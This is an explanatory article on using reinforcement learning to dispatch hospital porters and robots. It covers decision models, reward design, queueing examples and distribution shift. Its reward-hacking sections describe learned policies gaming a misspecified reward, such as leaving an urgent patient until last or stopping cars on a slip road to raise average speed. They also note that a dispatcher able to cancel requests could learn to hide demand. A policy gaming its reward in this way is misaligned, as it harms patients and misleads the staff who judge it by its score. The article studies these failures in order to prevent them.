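# Reinforcement learning for hospital transport dispatch: when a learned policy is safe to use

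## How hospital transport is dispatched and what a learned policy would decide

Hospital transport means moving patients, specimens, medicines and equipment between departments. Porters, called transporters or orderlies in some countries, do most of this work. They push beds and wheelchairs, accompany patients who can walk, and carry blood samples to the laboratory. In some hospitals, driverless robots also deliver goods. Dispatch is deciding which porter or robot takes which waiting job, and when.

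Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trying them out and scoring the results. Researchers have begun to apply it to dispatch. Whether a hospital can safely let such a program make dispatch decisions depends first on what those decisions involve and who makes them now.

### The work, and what a late job costs

A medium-sized hospital carries out up to 1,000 transports a day, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Krankenhauslogistik und in betrieblichen Prozessen* (Kaczmarek and Wibbeling, 2025), a German overview of artificial intelligence in hospital logistics. At that rate, a new job arrives every 86 seconds on average over 24 hours. A record from the University Medical Center Freiburg shows 33,079 requests on 92 dates, or about 360 a day. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) built a simulation on that record in *A State Based Dispatch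 Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*. They had to invent many of the details because the record gives origins, destinations and request times but no completion times, staffing, priorities or deadlines.

Hospital transport teams are small. For *Patient Transport in Hospitals*, Klein and Thielen (2024) interviewed the people who organise patient transport at five hospitals in Germany and the Netherlands. The largest had 1,700 beds and 36 transport staff; one with 560 beds had five. Not every porter can take every job. Some patients need oxygen or monitoring on the way, infectious patients need isolation and protective clothing, and a patient affected by medication may need a medically trained escort.

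When a patient reaches radiology late, the scanner and its staff stand idle, and the department may have to move later appointments, which delays further transports. A late trip to the operating theatre can postpone or cancel an operation. The laboratory cannot test a specimen until it arrives, so a late delivery also delays the doctor who needs the result. Empty wheelchairs must also be returned to their storage places. At one of the five hospitals nobody planned these returns, and porters then lacked wheelchairs when they came to collect patients.

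Better dispatch would not prevent every delay, because choosing a different porter does not make a patient ready any sooner. *How to Manage Red Alert in Emergency and Disaster Unit* (Heydari, Lai and Zhou, 2021) compares porter services in London and Vancouver and describes an earlier study in which researchers followed Vancouver's porters at work. Pickups there were slow because patients were not ready, porters arrived without the right equipment, or jobs turned out to need a second person. The paper's figures are inconsistent (it gives Vancouver's yearly caseload as 300,000 in one place and 30,000 in another), so it is more useful for identifying the causes of delay than for measuring them.

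### The usual methods

One of the five hospitals that Klein and Thielen visited has no dispatcher. Each morning a member of staff draws up a roster that gives every porter one kind of job, such as all trips to and from radiology, and the departments receive the list with telephone numbers. A nurse who needs a transport rings the porter assigned to that kind of job. The other four hospitals use software. The ward enters a request, the software forwards it to one or several porters, and a porter accepts it on a smartphone. The algorithm that picks which porters to notify is proprietary. As far as the interviewers could learn, it evens out the number of jobs among porters in quiet periods and optimises nothing else. Nurses and other clinical staff who move patients themselves still arrange those trips by telephone.

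A dispatcher, human or automatic, can do much of the job with a few simple rules. First come, first served takes the oldest request first. Another rule sends the nearest free porter. Priority classes put urgent jobs ahead of others. Heydari and colleagues list normal, urgent and very urgent in London, and routine, "ASAP" and "STAT" (immediately) in Vancouver. Hospitals can combine these rules. Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation sorts the queue by priority, then deadline, then order of entry, and its later version assigns the job to the nearest available worker.

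Robots complicate the rule, because a robot needs someone to load it and someone to receive the goods, and it competes with people for lifts. Siwek and Świetlicka therefore wrote a rule that gives a job to a robot only if conditions on staff availability, time to the deadline, how busy the lifts are and several other quantities are all met. A policy is any such mapping from the present situation to a dispatch decision. Theirs is quite elaborate, but they wrote it by hand, and anyone can trace why a job went to a robot. A learned policy comes from reinforcement learning instead. Researchers compare it with a simple method called the baseline rule, which is often to send the nearest free porter.

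Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, is a middle ground between the simple rules and learning. Klein and Thielen searched its literature in October 2024 and found 22 papers on non-emergency patient transport within and between hospitals. The most common model is the dial-a-ride problem, in which the planner must find the cheapest set of tours that takes each person from their pickup point to their destination within their time window. Most of the papers formulate this as an integer program, a system of equations and inequalities in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Many add heuristics, quick methods that build a decent plan job by job and then try to improve it. When a new request comes in, the usual response is to re-optimise all or part of the plan.

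Only one of the 22 methods went into daily use, a system that Hanne, Melo and Nickel described in 2009. The search covered academic work, so it is weak evidence about the software that vendors sell. The most common reason in the papers for methods not being adopted is that the models could not handle uncertainty. Half of the 22 assume that the planner knows every request and travel time beforehand, but wards often request a transport just before they need it. Some methods were too slow to use in practice, and others left out constraints that hospitals need. For example, only six papers account for staff skills.

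### A small case: two porters, three jobs

Reinforcement learning treats the requests that nobody has made yet as part of the problem. An invented case shows why they matter. Porter A stands in the ward block and porter B beside the emergency department. Three jobs are waiting, in this order of arrival:

- Return a wheelchair from the ward block to a distant store, 20 minutes from pickup to drop-off. Porter A is 3 minutes away from it, porter B 6.
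- Take a patient from the ward block to the CT scanner, which is next to the emergency department, 10 minutes. Porter A is 1 minute away, porter B 6.
- Carry a blood specimen from the emergency department to the laboratory, 5 minutes. Porter B is 1 minute away, as is anyone at the scanner.

The walk from the laboratory back to the ward block takes 4 minutes. One job has to wait until a porter is free. The table shows three ways to begin, with all times in minutes from now.

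| First assignments | Wheelchair waits | Patient waits | Specimen waits | Total wait | Porters free again at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair, B patient | 3 | 6 | 17 | 26 | 22 and 23 |
| A patient, B specimen | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 and 30 |
| A wheelchair, B specimen | 3 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 20 and 23 |

Serving requests first come, first served and sending the nearest free porter gives the first row. The total wait in the second row is less than half as long, but a priority class for patients and specimens would achieve this without a learned policy.

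The last column is harder to judge. In the second row, porter A is free beside the scanner from minute 11, while porter B is busy with the wheelchair until minute 30. If an urgent request comes from the emergency department at minute 12, porter A can go at once, whereas under the first plan nobody is free before minute 16. But if two urgent requests come at minute 24, the first plan has both porters available and the second has only one. So the better choice depends on what is likely to happen in the next half hour. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots, because each assignment changes where a robot will be later, when it will be free, and which future requests it can serve. They call a rule that looks only at the current jobs "myopic".

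The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains in a tutorial for hospital planners. Its parts apply to hospital transport as follows.

- The *state* $S_t$ is everything the dispatcher knows at decision $t$ that bears on what comes next: where both porters are, when each will be free, which jobs are waiting and for how long, and the time of day.
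- The *action* $A_t$ is an assignment, such as "A takes the patient, B the specimen". Keeping a porter in reserve can be an action too.
- The *transition* is the move to the next state. It is partly a matter of chance, since a lift may be slow or a new request may come in, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state.
- The *reward* $R_{t+1}$ is the number that the learning program receives after the action. Here it could be minus the minutes that all jobs together spent waiting since the last decision.

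The process also needs a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first reward counts in full and the fourth counts for $0.9^3$, or about 0.73 of its size. The sum of all rewards weighted in this way is the discounted return. A policy, written $\pi$, assigns an action to each state, and the aim of the training is to find the policy with the largest expected return over the $T$ decisions of, say, one shift:

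$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid S_0, \pi\,], \qquad G = R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}R_T$$

Here $G$ is the discounted return, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over all chance outcomes when the shift starts in state $S_0$ and the dispatcher follows $\pi$.

With $\gamma = 1$ and no new requests, the three rows of the table have returns of −26, −12 and −14. The third return is only slightly worse than the second, although the third row brings a patient to a scanner ten minutes late, because the reward gives a minute the same weight for a wheelchair as for a patient. The program maximizes the return under whatever reward it is given, and choosing a good reward is a separate problem.

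One more quantity does much of the work in practice. The *action value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It obeys a recursion that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma\, q_\pi(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})\mid S_t=s, A_t=a\right]$$

The value of an assignment is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The last column of the table enters through the second term. A dispatcher who knew these values for the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

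For a tiny hospital, a computer can find the values exactly by working through every state repeatedly (dynamic programming). A real hospital has too many states for this. Ten porters who may each be in any of 20 places give about ten trillion arrangements, before counting any jobs. So reinforcement learning approximates the values instead.

### Training in advance and planning on the spot

Some methods do the heavy computation before the policy goes to work. A Q-network is a neural network that takes a state and returns an estimated action value for each possible assignment. Training usually takes place in a simulator. The program tries an assignment, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its old estimate a little way towards the new evidence:

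$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, and $\alpha$ the step size. Suppose the network's estimate for an assignment is −20. Five minutes of waiting then accumulate before the next state, so $r = -5$, and the best action in that state has an estimated value of −9. With $\gamma = 1$ these add up to −14, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from −20 to −19.4. (In a network, the program adjusts the internal weights to move the estimate in that direction, rather than overwriting a single entry.) After very many such updates, the estimates may be good enough to act on.

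Policy-gradient methods choose actions from a set of probabilities for each state, rather than from a value table. Training raises the probabilities of actions that led to higher returns. *NurseSchedRL* (Koduri, 2025) used proximal policy optimisation, a popular policy-gradient method, to assign nurses to patients in a simulated hospital. A mask removes assignments that would break a constraint, so the policy can choose only feasible ones. Masking would also suit porter dispatch, where a patient on a monitor needs a porter with the right training.

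Either way, the finished policy answers quickly. Its knowledge of the hospital, though, dates from its training.

Rollout, by contrast, does its computation at the moment of decision. Garces and colleagues use it to dispatch hospital robots. At each decision, the program lists a few candidate assignments, including the option to wait. It then samples requests that might arrive over the rest of the period, using a model fitted to past demand. For each candidate, it simulates these possible futures, with a simple base policy making all later decisions, and adds up the costs. It carries out the candidate with the lowest estimated cost and repeats the process when something changes. The program uses the sampled requests only to compare candidates and does not send robots to serve them.

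In the small case, rollout would simulate perhaps a hundred possible versions of the next half hour for each row of the table. The second row comes out best if urgent calls usually come one at a time and soon, but it may not if they tend to come in pairs around minute 24.

Wu and colleagues make a related distinction between model-based methods, which learn or already have a model of how the system behaves, and model-free methods, which learn from experience without one. Rollout needs a model. A Q-network is model-free in this sense even if its experience comes from a simulator. For a hospital, the practical difference is that errors in a policy trained in advance can come from its training conditions, while errors in rollout can come from its forecast or from the model used to simulate that forecast.

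### Who decides: four levels of automation

How much authority a hospital gives a policy is separate from how the policy finds its answer. Kaczmarek and Wibbeling sort applications of artificial intelligence into four levels. The classification comes from a December 2023 white paper by their institute, Fraunhofer IML, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Krankenhaus*, which drew on a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank about the remote control of undersea machines.

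| Level | What the computer does | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Notices that a decision is due and passes it on | Interpreting the data, deciding, acting |
| 2. Analyse | Recommends specific actions | Choosing among them and acting |
| 3. Plan and decide | Makes the plan and the decision | Control over carrying it out |
| 4. Execute | Decides and carries out | No part in the normal run |

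At level 2, a dispatch policy recommends an action, such as "send porter A to the patient", and the dispatcher may do something else. From level 3 upwards, the policy controls dispatch itself. Kaczmarek and Wibbeling place intelligent transport dispatch at level 3 and autonomous transport robots at level 4. With porters, the line between recommendation and control is slightly blurred, because a porter who gets an instruction on a phone can still object that the patient is not ready. A robot fleet lacks this check unless someone builds it in.

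A dispatch system's level on this scale doesn't depend on whether its policy was learned. The software in four of Klein and Thielen's five hospitals already picks which porters to notify without asking a dispatcher, which is close to level 3, and nothing in their account suggests that it learned to do so. A hospital could also run a sophisticated learned policy at level 2 and let people overrule it.

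Written rules still predominate in hospital logistics, according to Kaczmarek and Wibbeling, and conventional dispatch systems assign jobs by fixed algorithms. Most of the learning systems in their overview were still in research or development in 2025, although general logistics had gone further. Fraunhofer IML's white paper argues that fixed systems reach their limits when staff or equipment are missing or something unforeseen happens. It describes KIK_Dispo, a publicly funded German project that set out to build a dispatcher that learns from earlier decisions and adapts to changing demand. This is a reasonable case for trying a learned policy, but it does not yet show that one would handle such disruptions better than a well-chosen rule.

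## How a badly chosen reward misdirects a dispatcher

One porter is free and five jobs are waiting: an urgent patient transfer that takes 30 minutes, and four specimen runs of 5 minutes each. If the porter does the short jobs first, the specimens wait 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes and the patient waits 20, so the mean wait is 10 minutes. If the patient goes first, the specimens wait 30, 35, 40 and 45 minutes, and the mean is 30. A program whose reward is minus the waiting time will therefore learn to leave the urgent patient until last.

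The obvious fix is to multiply the urgent patient's minutes by a weight $w$. The total weighted wait is then $30 + 20w$ if the short jobs go first and 150 if the patient does, so the patient goes first only when $w$ is above 6. A weight of 5 produces the same schedule as no weight, even though it counts each of the patient's minutes five times as much.

Queueing theory has a general rule for this choice. Take two neighbouring jobs in a queue, with durations $p_1$ and $p_2$ and waiting costs of $c_1$ and $c_2$ per minute. Whichever goes first delays the other by its own duration. Doing job 1 first costs $c_2p_1$ and doing job 2 first costs $c_1p_2$, so job 1 should go first when

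$$\frac{c_1}{p_1} > \frac{c_2}{p_2}.$$

Repeating the comparison along the queue puts the jobs in order of waiting cost divided by duration. This is the c-mu rule, where $c$ is the waiting cost and $\mu$ is the service rate, or one divided by the mean duration. In the example, the patient's ratio is $w/30$ and a specimen's is $1/5$, so the threshold is again $w = 6$.

The rule gives the lowest average cost for a single server when jobs arrive at random, nobody interrupts a job, and the cost rises in proportion to the wait. Hospital transport doesn't meet these conditions, since there are several porters and the time a job takes depends on where the last one ended. The rule is still a useful check on a proposed reward, because before anyone trains a policy, a hospital that knows its typical job durations can work out roughly which jobs the reward will put last.

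A steady flow of requests makes the problem worse. If a new specimen run comes in every 5 minutes, a porter who always takes the shortest job never gets to the patient. If the hospital computes its mean wait over completed jobs, the mean leaves out this patient's wait.

### Other common rewards

Most of the other measures that a hospital might use as a reward give the same answer in this example.

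| Measure | Short jobs first | Urgent patient first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 10 min | 30 min |
| Jobs started within 15 min | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Jobs completed in the first 30 min | 4 | 1 |
| Longest wait | 20 min | 45 min |
| Urgent patient's wait | 20 min | 0 min |

The share of jobs within a target time has another fault as a reward. Once the patient has waited 15 minutes, the job is late, and the dispatcher can no longer earn any reward for it. If four more specimen requests arrive at minute 20, the dispatcher earns more by serving all four first, which leaves the patient waiting 40 minutes. The reward for serving them first would be just as large if the patient had already waited three hours.

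A reward that counts completed jobs favours short ones whenever the porters cannot finish everything, so long transfers pile up towards the end of the shift. The reward also depends on how jobs are recorded, such as whether a round with four blood tubes counts as one job or four.

Distance walked is an attractive basis for a reward because a hospital can measure it easily and porters would like to walk less. But jobs on a remote ward take many steps, so a dispatcher scores best under this reward by letting that ward's requests wait until a porter happens to be nearby. Eight of the 22 papers that Klein and Thielen reviewed minimise travel without a patient. One of the eight, from 2024, has no other objective, but it uses time windows to limit waits. Only 12 of the 22 papers include patients' waiting time in the objective.

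All the time-based measures also need time stamps, which staff often enter themselves. A porter who presses "finished" on leaving the ward makes the job look shorter than it was, and a policy trained on such records will assign the next job too early. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) found that staff had left many of the times blank in their one week of records for 184 children's heart-ultrasound and fetal appointments. If staff skip entries mostly when they are busy, the records will be least complete for the hours that matter most. One hospital in Klein and Thielen's interviews has porters scan a code at the pickup point and another on the patient's wristband, then do the same on arrival, which makes false or forgotten entries less likely.

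### What the reward usually leaves out

Transport staff walk up to 18 miles a day, according to a figure that Klein and Thielen cite. People at all five hospitals they visited said that keeping porters' workload down and sharing it fairly was very important, yet only two of the 22 papers model physical load. In those two, load depends on factors such as tour length, the patient's weight, and whether the patient travels in a bed or a wheelchair. Giving each porter the same number of jobs, as one hospital's software does in quiet periods, does not even out the physical load. One interviewee described a spiral in which overwork leads to sick leave, which leaves more work for everyone else. A reward summed over a single shift omits this harm because it occurs weeks later.

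Patients can also wait after they are picked up. Klein and Thielen's definition of patient waiting time includes the wait after an early arrival. If the reward counts waiting only until pickup, it does not penalize bringing someone to radiology 40 minutes early, although the patient spends those minutes in a corridor. A reward based on idle equipment does not penalize a late return trip either, because a patient waiting outside the scanner after an exam does not keep it idle.

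A hospital-wide average can hide one ward that always waits. Zhao (2026), in the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit that shows up in the data, which then seems to justify giving it even fewer. In transport, this might happen if nurses on a badly served ward stopped requesting porters and moved patients themselves. The records would show falling demand there, and a policy trained on those records would send porters elsewhere. Designers also have to define fairness before they can put it in a reward. Equal waits for every ward and equal harm from waiting are different aims, and they lead to different schedules when porters are scarce.

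### Reward hacking

These are all cases of reward misspecification, a gap between what the reward measures and what the hospital wants. Optimising such a reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the program's score rises while the real result gets worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two overlapping sources of reward hacking. The reward may be flawed, as in the examples above, or the training environment may lack a constraint that its designers took for granted. A hospital simulator would have the second fault if the policy could cancel requests and make them disappear without penalty.

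Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward used in training (the proxy), and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

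Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the specimen example, suppose the proxy is the negative of the total wait, and the true reward is the same except that the patient's wait is multiplied by 10. Switching from urgent-first to short-first raises the proxy from −150 to −50 but lowers the true reward from −150 to −230.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another while being worse for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. In this example, omissions are harmless if the omitted rooms combined matter less than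 any single room the reward counts.

Their main theorem gives a much stricter condition. On the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each one multiplied by how often the policy gets there, with later visits discounted. A reward function is therefore a list of weights on visit counts, and if policies can vary freely, two lists that point in different directions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered.

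The problem is easier with a finite list of policies, because for any reward there is some simpler or different one that never reverses its ranking. A hospital choosing among six written rules can also score each rule on every measure it cares about to see whether the proposed reward reverses the order of any pair. It cannot do this for all the policies that a neural network might represent.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single reversed pair of policies is enough to meet it, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find the pair. So the theorem shows that almost any practical dispatch reward could mislead, but it does not show how often one does.

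### Experiments with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained policies on them, and scored those policies with the true reward. They also varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively.

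A traffic example resembles the neglect of a remote ward. Learned policies controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. They were meant to shorten the average journey time but were rewarded for average speed. Policies with small networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Policies with larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but a few people did not move at all.

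Pan and colleagues sorted the nine faults into three types, all of which have counterparts in dispatch. Four rewards had the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, like a weight of 5 on an urgent patient. Four replaced what mattered with something related, as when a hospital uses distance instead of waiting time. One measured only part of the system, as a clock that stops at pickup does. The fall in true score occurred in one of the four cases with wrong proportions (though longer training also lowered the score in another), three of the four substitutions, and the one partial measure. Nine cases that the researchers built themselves are far too few to give rates, but they suggest worrying more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights.

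A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent the true score from falling. The correlation was positive in most of the environments, including some where the true score fell. In a hospital's past records, porters who walk less may well have shorter queues, but a policy trained to reduce walking could still do so without shortening queues.

These experiments are four years old and none involves a hospital's porters. The echo-lab simulation by Sun and colleagues is closer to dispatch. Their program assigns rooms and sonographers to waiting patients, and every minute it incurs 4 penalty points for each waiting patient who came on time and 2 for each who came late. Early patients incur no penalty until ten minutes before their appointment. The trained policy tended to leave early patients waiting even when it could have served them, whereas the best hand-written rule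 used spare rooms for them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. Earlier in training, the program had also left rooms and staff unused while suitable patients waited, so they added a penalty of 10 to stop it. This idleness may have been poor learning rather than an exploit, since leaving patients waiting already incurred penalty points. Sun and colleagues chose the weights informally and tested no others. They judged the policy by minutes of weighted waiting time, which is related to the reward but not identical to it.

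### People game measures too

Waiting-time targets had similar effects on people long before anyone trained a policy on them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reviews how the English health service responded to the targets of the early 2000s. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be life-threatening within eight minutes. In some services the recorded times bunched just below eight minutes, with very few just above, and inspectors found that staff had altered some of them. Services also differed in when they started the clock. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival, and some patients waited in ambulances outside until the department was ready to see them within that limit.

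Reported waits improved under the targets, but Bevan and Hood objected that nobody had checked well enough to tell how much of the improvement was real. A hospital that judges a learned dispatcher by the reward it was trained to maximize would also be unable to tell.

A program that only assigns porters cannot falsify a time stamp. If it can also merge, cancel or reschedule requests, it could use some of the same tricks as staff, and it may learn them in training without anyone intending it. Staff can still game the measure too, for example by marking routine requests as urgent.

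### Reporting objectives separately

The simplest remedy is to judge a policy by more than one number. Twelve of the 22 patient-transport papers combine several aims into a weighted sum, and only two keep them separate. One of these two ranks the aims and improves a lower-ranked aim only where this does not harm a higher-ranked one. A learning program usually still needs a single number to train on, but the hospital can also report the urgent patients' waits, the longest waits, each ward's waits and the porters' load. The table for the specimen example shows why this helps. Its first four rows all favour doing the short jobs first, and only the row for the urgent patient shows the disadvantage of doing so.

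Zhao argues that researchers should also treat the effect of changing the weights as a main result. If a small change produces a very different policy, the hospital's priorities are unsettled. In the example, weights of 5 and 7 give opposite schedules, so someone has to decide which is right. Researchers can easily test this in a simulator, although they have to train a new policy for each set of weights. The test cannot reveal harm to something that nobody measures.

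### Asking clinicians for the weights

Someone must still choose the weights for training. A doctor asked how many times more important an urgent patient is than a specimen will give a number, but probably won't stand by it after seeing the schedule it produces. Choosing between schedules is easier. In the specimen example, a doctor who would move the patient first is giving the patient a weight above 6. If the transfer took 60 minutes, the threshold would be 12. If the same doctor would then send the specimens first, the weight is between 6 and 12, and further questions narrow the range.

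The answers may show that no constant weight fits. The threshold does not depend on the number of specimen runs. With one run instead of four, either the patient would wait 5 minutes or the specimen would wait 30, and the ratio is still 6. But a doctor could reasonably accept a 5-minute wait for the patient and refuse a 20-minute one. For that doctor, the harm from waiting grows faster than the length of the wait.

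A squared penalty can represent this. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025) uses one for operating theatres, with a separate weight for each type of patient. In the specimen example, squared waits with a weight of 12 make it best to do two or three specimen runs and then take the patient. A constant penalty per minute never makes this compromise strictly best. The weight still matters when waits are squared. With a weight of 1, the patient still goes last, because the specimens would otherwise wait up to 45 minutes.

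Some evidence suggests that checking a reward against people's preferences helps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of possible runs matches a person's. In its study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, access to this measure raised the success rate in picking rewards that led to good policies by 41%. The practitioners were working on a toy problem, so the result is only weak evidence that the measure would help clinicians, who must weigh a delayed operation against a late blood test.

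*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses people's preferences to correct an existing reward. The method trains a policy on the faulty reward, then asks people to choose between its runs and those of a reference policy. It learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour people disliked, and repeats the process. A hospital's baseline rule would be a natural reference policy.

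They tested this on three of the simulated tasks from Pan and colleagues and on a small grid world. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative and produced policies better than the reference in all four. But a computer generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, so no clinician judged anything. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again, so a repair that works at the end of one training run may fail in the next.

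Neither method settles whose preferences should count. A laboratory manager and a surgeon may give quite different answers about the specimen example, and averaging them sets priorities that neither of them chose. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective and tracing each term of the reward back to the person who asked for it. Some requirements should be hard limits on what the policy may do instead of weighted terms in the reward, because a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh even a large penalty.

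### Inspecting the decisions

The remaining check is to look at what the policy does. Sun and colleagues ran their simulator under the best written rule, gave the learned policy the same situations, and listed every moment when the two would have acted differently. On more than 80% of the simulated days, they never differed. The differences on the remaining days were enough to reveal that the policy neglected early patients, which did not show in the average waiting times. A dispatcher with no training in machine learning could review a list like this for a hospital's porters.

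The method covers only situations that arise under the written rule. A learned policy that leaves porters in unusual places will create new situations, so someone also has to inspect simulated shifts run under that policy.

Automatic inspection has done less well. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The sudden changes in their experiments also mean that an inspection applies only to the policy inspected, so the hospital has to inspect again after retraining or moving to a larger network.

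## What happens when demand, staffing or the building changes

A dispatch policy can pass its tests in September and perform badly in January, even though nobody has altered it, because the hospital has changed. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Ordinary variation doesn't count. Monday mornings are busier than Sunday nights, but a policy trained on whole weeks, with the day and hour as part of its state, will have data from both in its training. Sun, Dai and Shi (2024), in *Inpatient Overflow Management with Proximal Policy Optimization*, built daily cycles of this kind into the training of a policy that assigns patients to wards.

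Some changes affect the transport requests. An influenza surge brings more patient moves, and more of the patients need isolation. A new scanner brings many patients to a part of the building that used to have few.

Other changes affect what happens after a dispatch decision rather than the requests themselves. When a lift breaks down, trips between floors take longer. Agency porters don't know the building, and some lack the training to accompany a monitored patient. If a corridor is closed, the porter who looks nearest on the floor plan may take the longest to arrive.

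The policy can also change conditions itself. It may leave porters in places where they never used to wait, or neglect routine jobs until ward staff start calling them urgent. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better forecast of requests won't help with a broken lift, nor will a corrected map stop wards from exaggerating urgency. Garces and colleagues say that all these kinds of change (in request patterns, robot availability, travel conditions and operating policies) can degrade a learned allocator.

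### One porter, two queues

Queueing theory can be used to calculate the harm in a simple case. One porter serves an urgent and a routine queue, always takes urgent jobs first, and never interrupts a job. Requests follow a Poisson process, arriving independently of one another at a steady average rate. Job times follow an exponential distribution with a mean $m$ of 10 minutes, so most jobs are short and a few are very long. Urgent jobs take up a share $\rho_1 = 0.2$ of the porter's time and routine jobs $\rho_2 = 0.6$. These shares, called loads, add up to a utilisation of 0.8.

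A new request first has to wait for the job in progress. The porter is busy with probability $\rho_1+\rho_2$, and an exponential job that is under way still needs 10 minutes on average, however long it has already taken. The mean delay from this cause is

$$W_0 = (\rho_1+\rho_2)\,m = 8 \text{ minutes}.$$

An urgent request also waits for the urgent jobs ahead of it, which add $\rho_1 W_1$ to its mean wait $W_1$. A routine request waits for everything ahead of it in both queues, and then for any urgent jobs that arrive in the meantime and overtake it:

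$$W_1 = W_0+\rho_1W_1, \qquad W_2 = W_0+\rho_1W_1+\rho_2W_2+\rho_1W_2.$$

Solving these gives

$$W_1=\frac{W_0}{1-\rho_1}, \qquad W_2=\frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_1-\rho_2)}.$$

The mean waits are therefore 10 minutes for urgent requests and 50 for routine ones. The table shows how three changes affect these waits, in minutes.

| Situation | Urgent load | Routine load | Urgent wait | Routine wait | Mean over all jobs |
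|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.60 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 15% more requests of both kinds | 0.23 | 0.69 | 12 | 149 | 115 |
| Every job takes 15% longer | 0.23 | 0.69 | 14 | 172 | 132 |
| A third of routine requests relabelled as urgent | 0.40 | 0.40 | 13 | 67 | 40 |

A 15% rise in demand triples the routine wait because it cuts the porter's spare time from 20% to 8%, and the routine wait varies inversely with spare time. A 25% rise would leave no spare time, and the routine queue would grow without limit. The urgent wait barely changes, so a hospital that monitors only urgent requests would miss the problem. Slower journeys lengthen waits slightly more than extra requests do, even though the number of requests stays the same.

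The table shows long-run averages, and a queue this busy takes several days of continuous operation to reach them, so a surge that lasts one afternoon does less harm than they suggest. Waits are also shorter with a team of porters who share jobs than with one porter at the same utilisation, but they rise just as steeply once the team has almost no spare time.

The last row shows a change that staff cause by responding to the dispatcher. Relabelling routine requests as urgent changes the order of the jobs but not their number or length, so the overall mean wait stays at 40 minutes. The relabelled requests wait 13 minutes instead of 50. Requests that were urgent all along wait 3 minutes longer, and those still labelled routine wait 17 minutes longer, which gives the remaining wards more reason to relabel. If every ward does it, the two queues merge and a truly urgent patient waits 40 minutes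 instead of 10.

Spare capacity offers some protection when the people who submit jobs adapt to the system. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) analyses a model in which each queue runs its own learning algorithm. If no queue receives more than $\lambda_{\max}$ jobs per time step, capacity must be more than $1/(1-\lambda_{\max})$ times total demand to guarantee that the queues stay under control. With $\lambda_{\max}=0.2$, the factor is 1.25. Hospital wards don't run such algorithms, so this number doesn't apply to them, but the result is a reason not to plan staff numbers as if the wards' behaviour were fixed.

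### Long queues are unfamiliar to a learned policy

Any policy would have trouble with 15% more work, but the extra work also takes a learned policy into states that it hardly saw in training. In the one-porter case, the share of time with at least $n$ jobs in the system is the utilisation raised to the power $n$. If 15% more work raises utilisation from 0.8 to 0.92, the share of time with 30 or more jobs rises from 0.12% to 8.2%.

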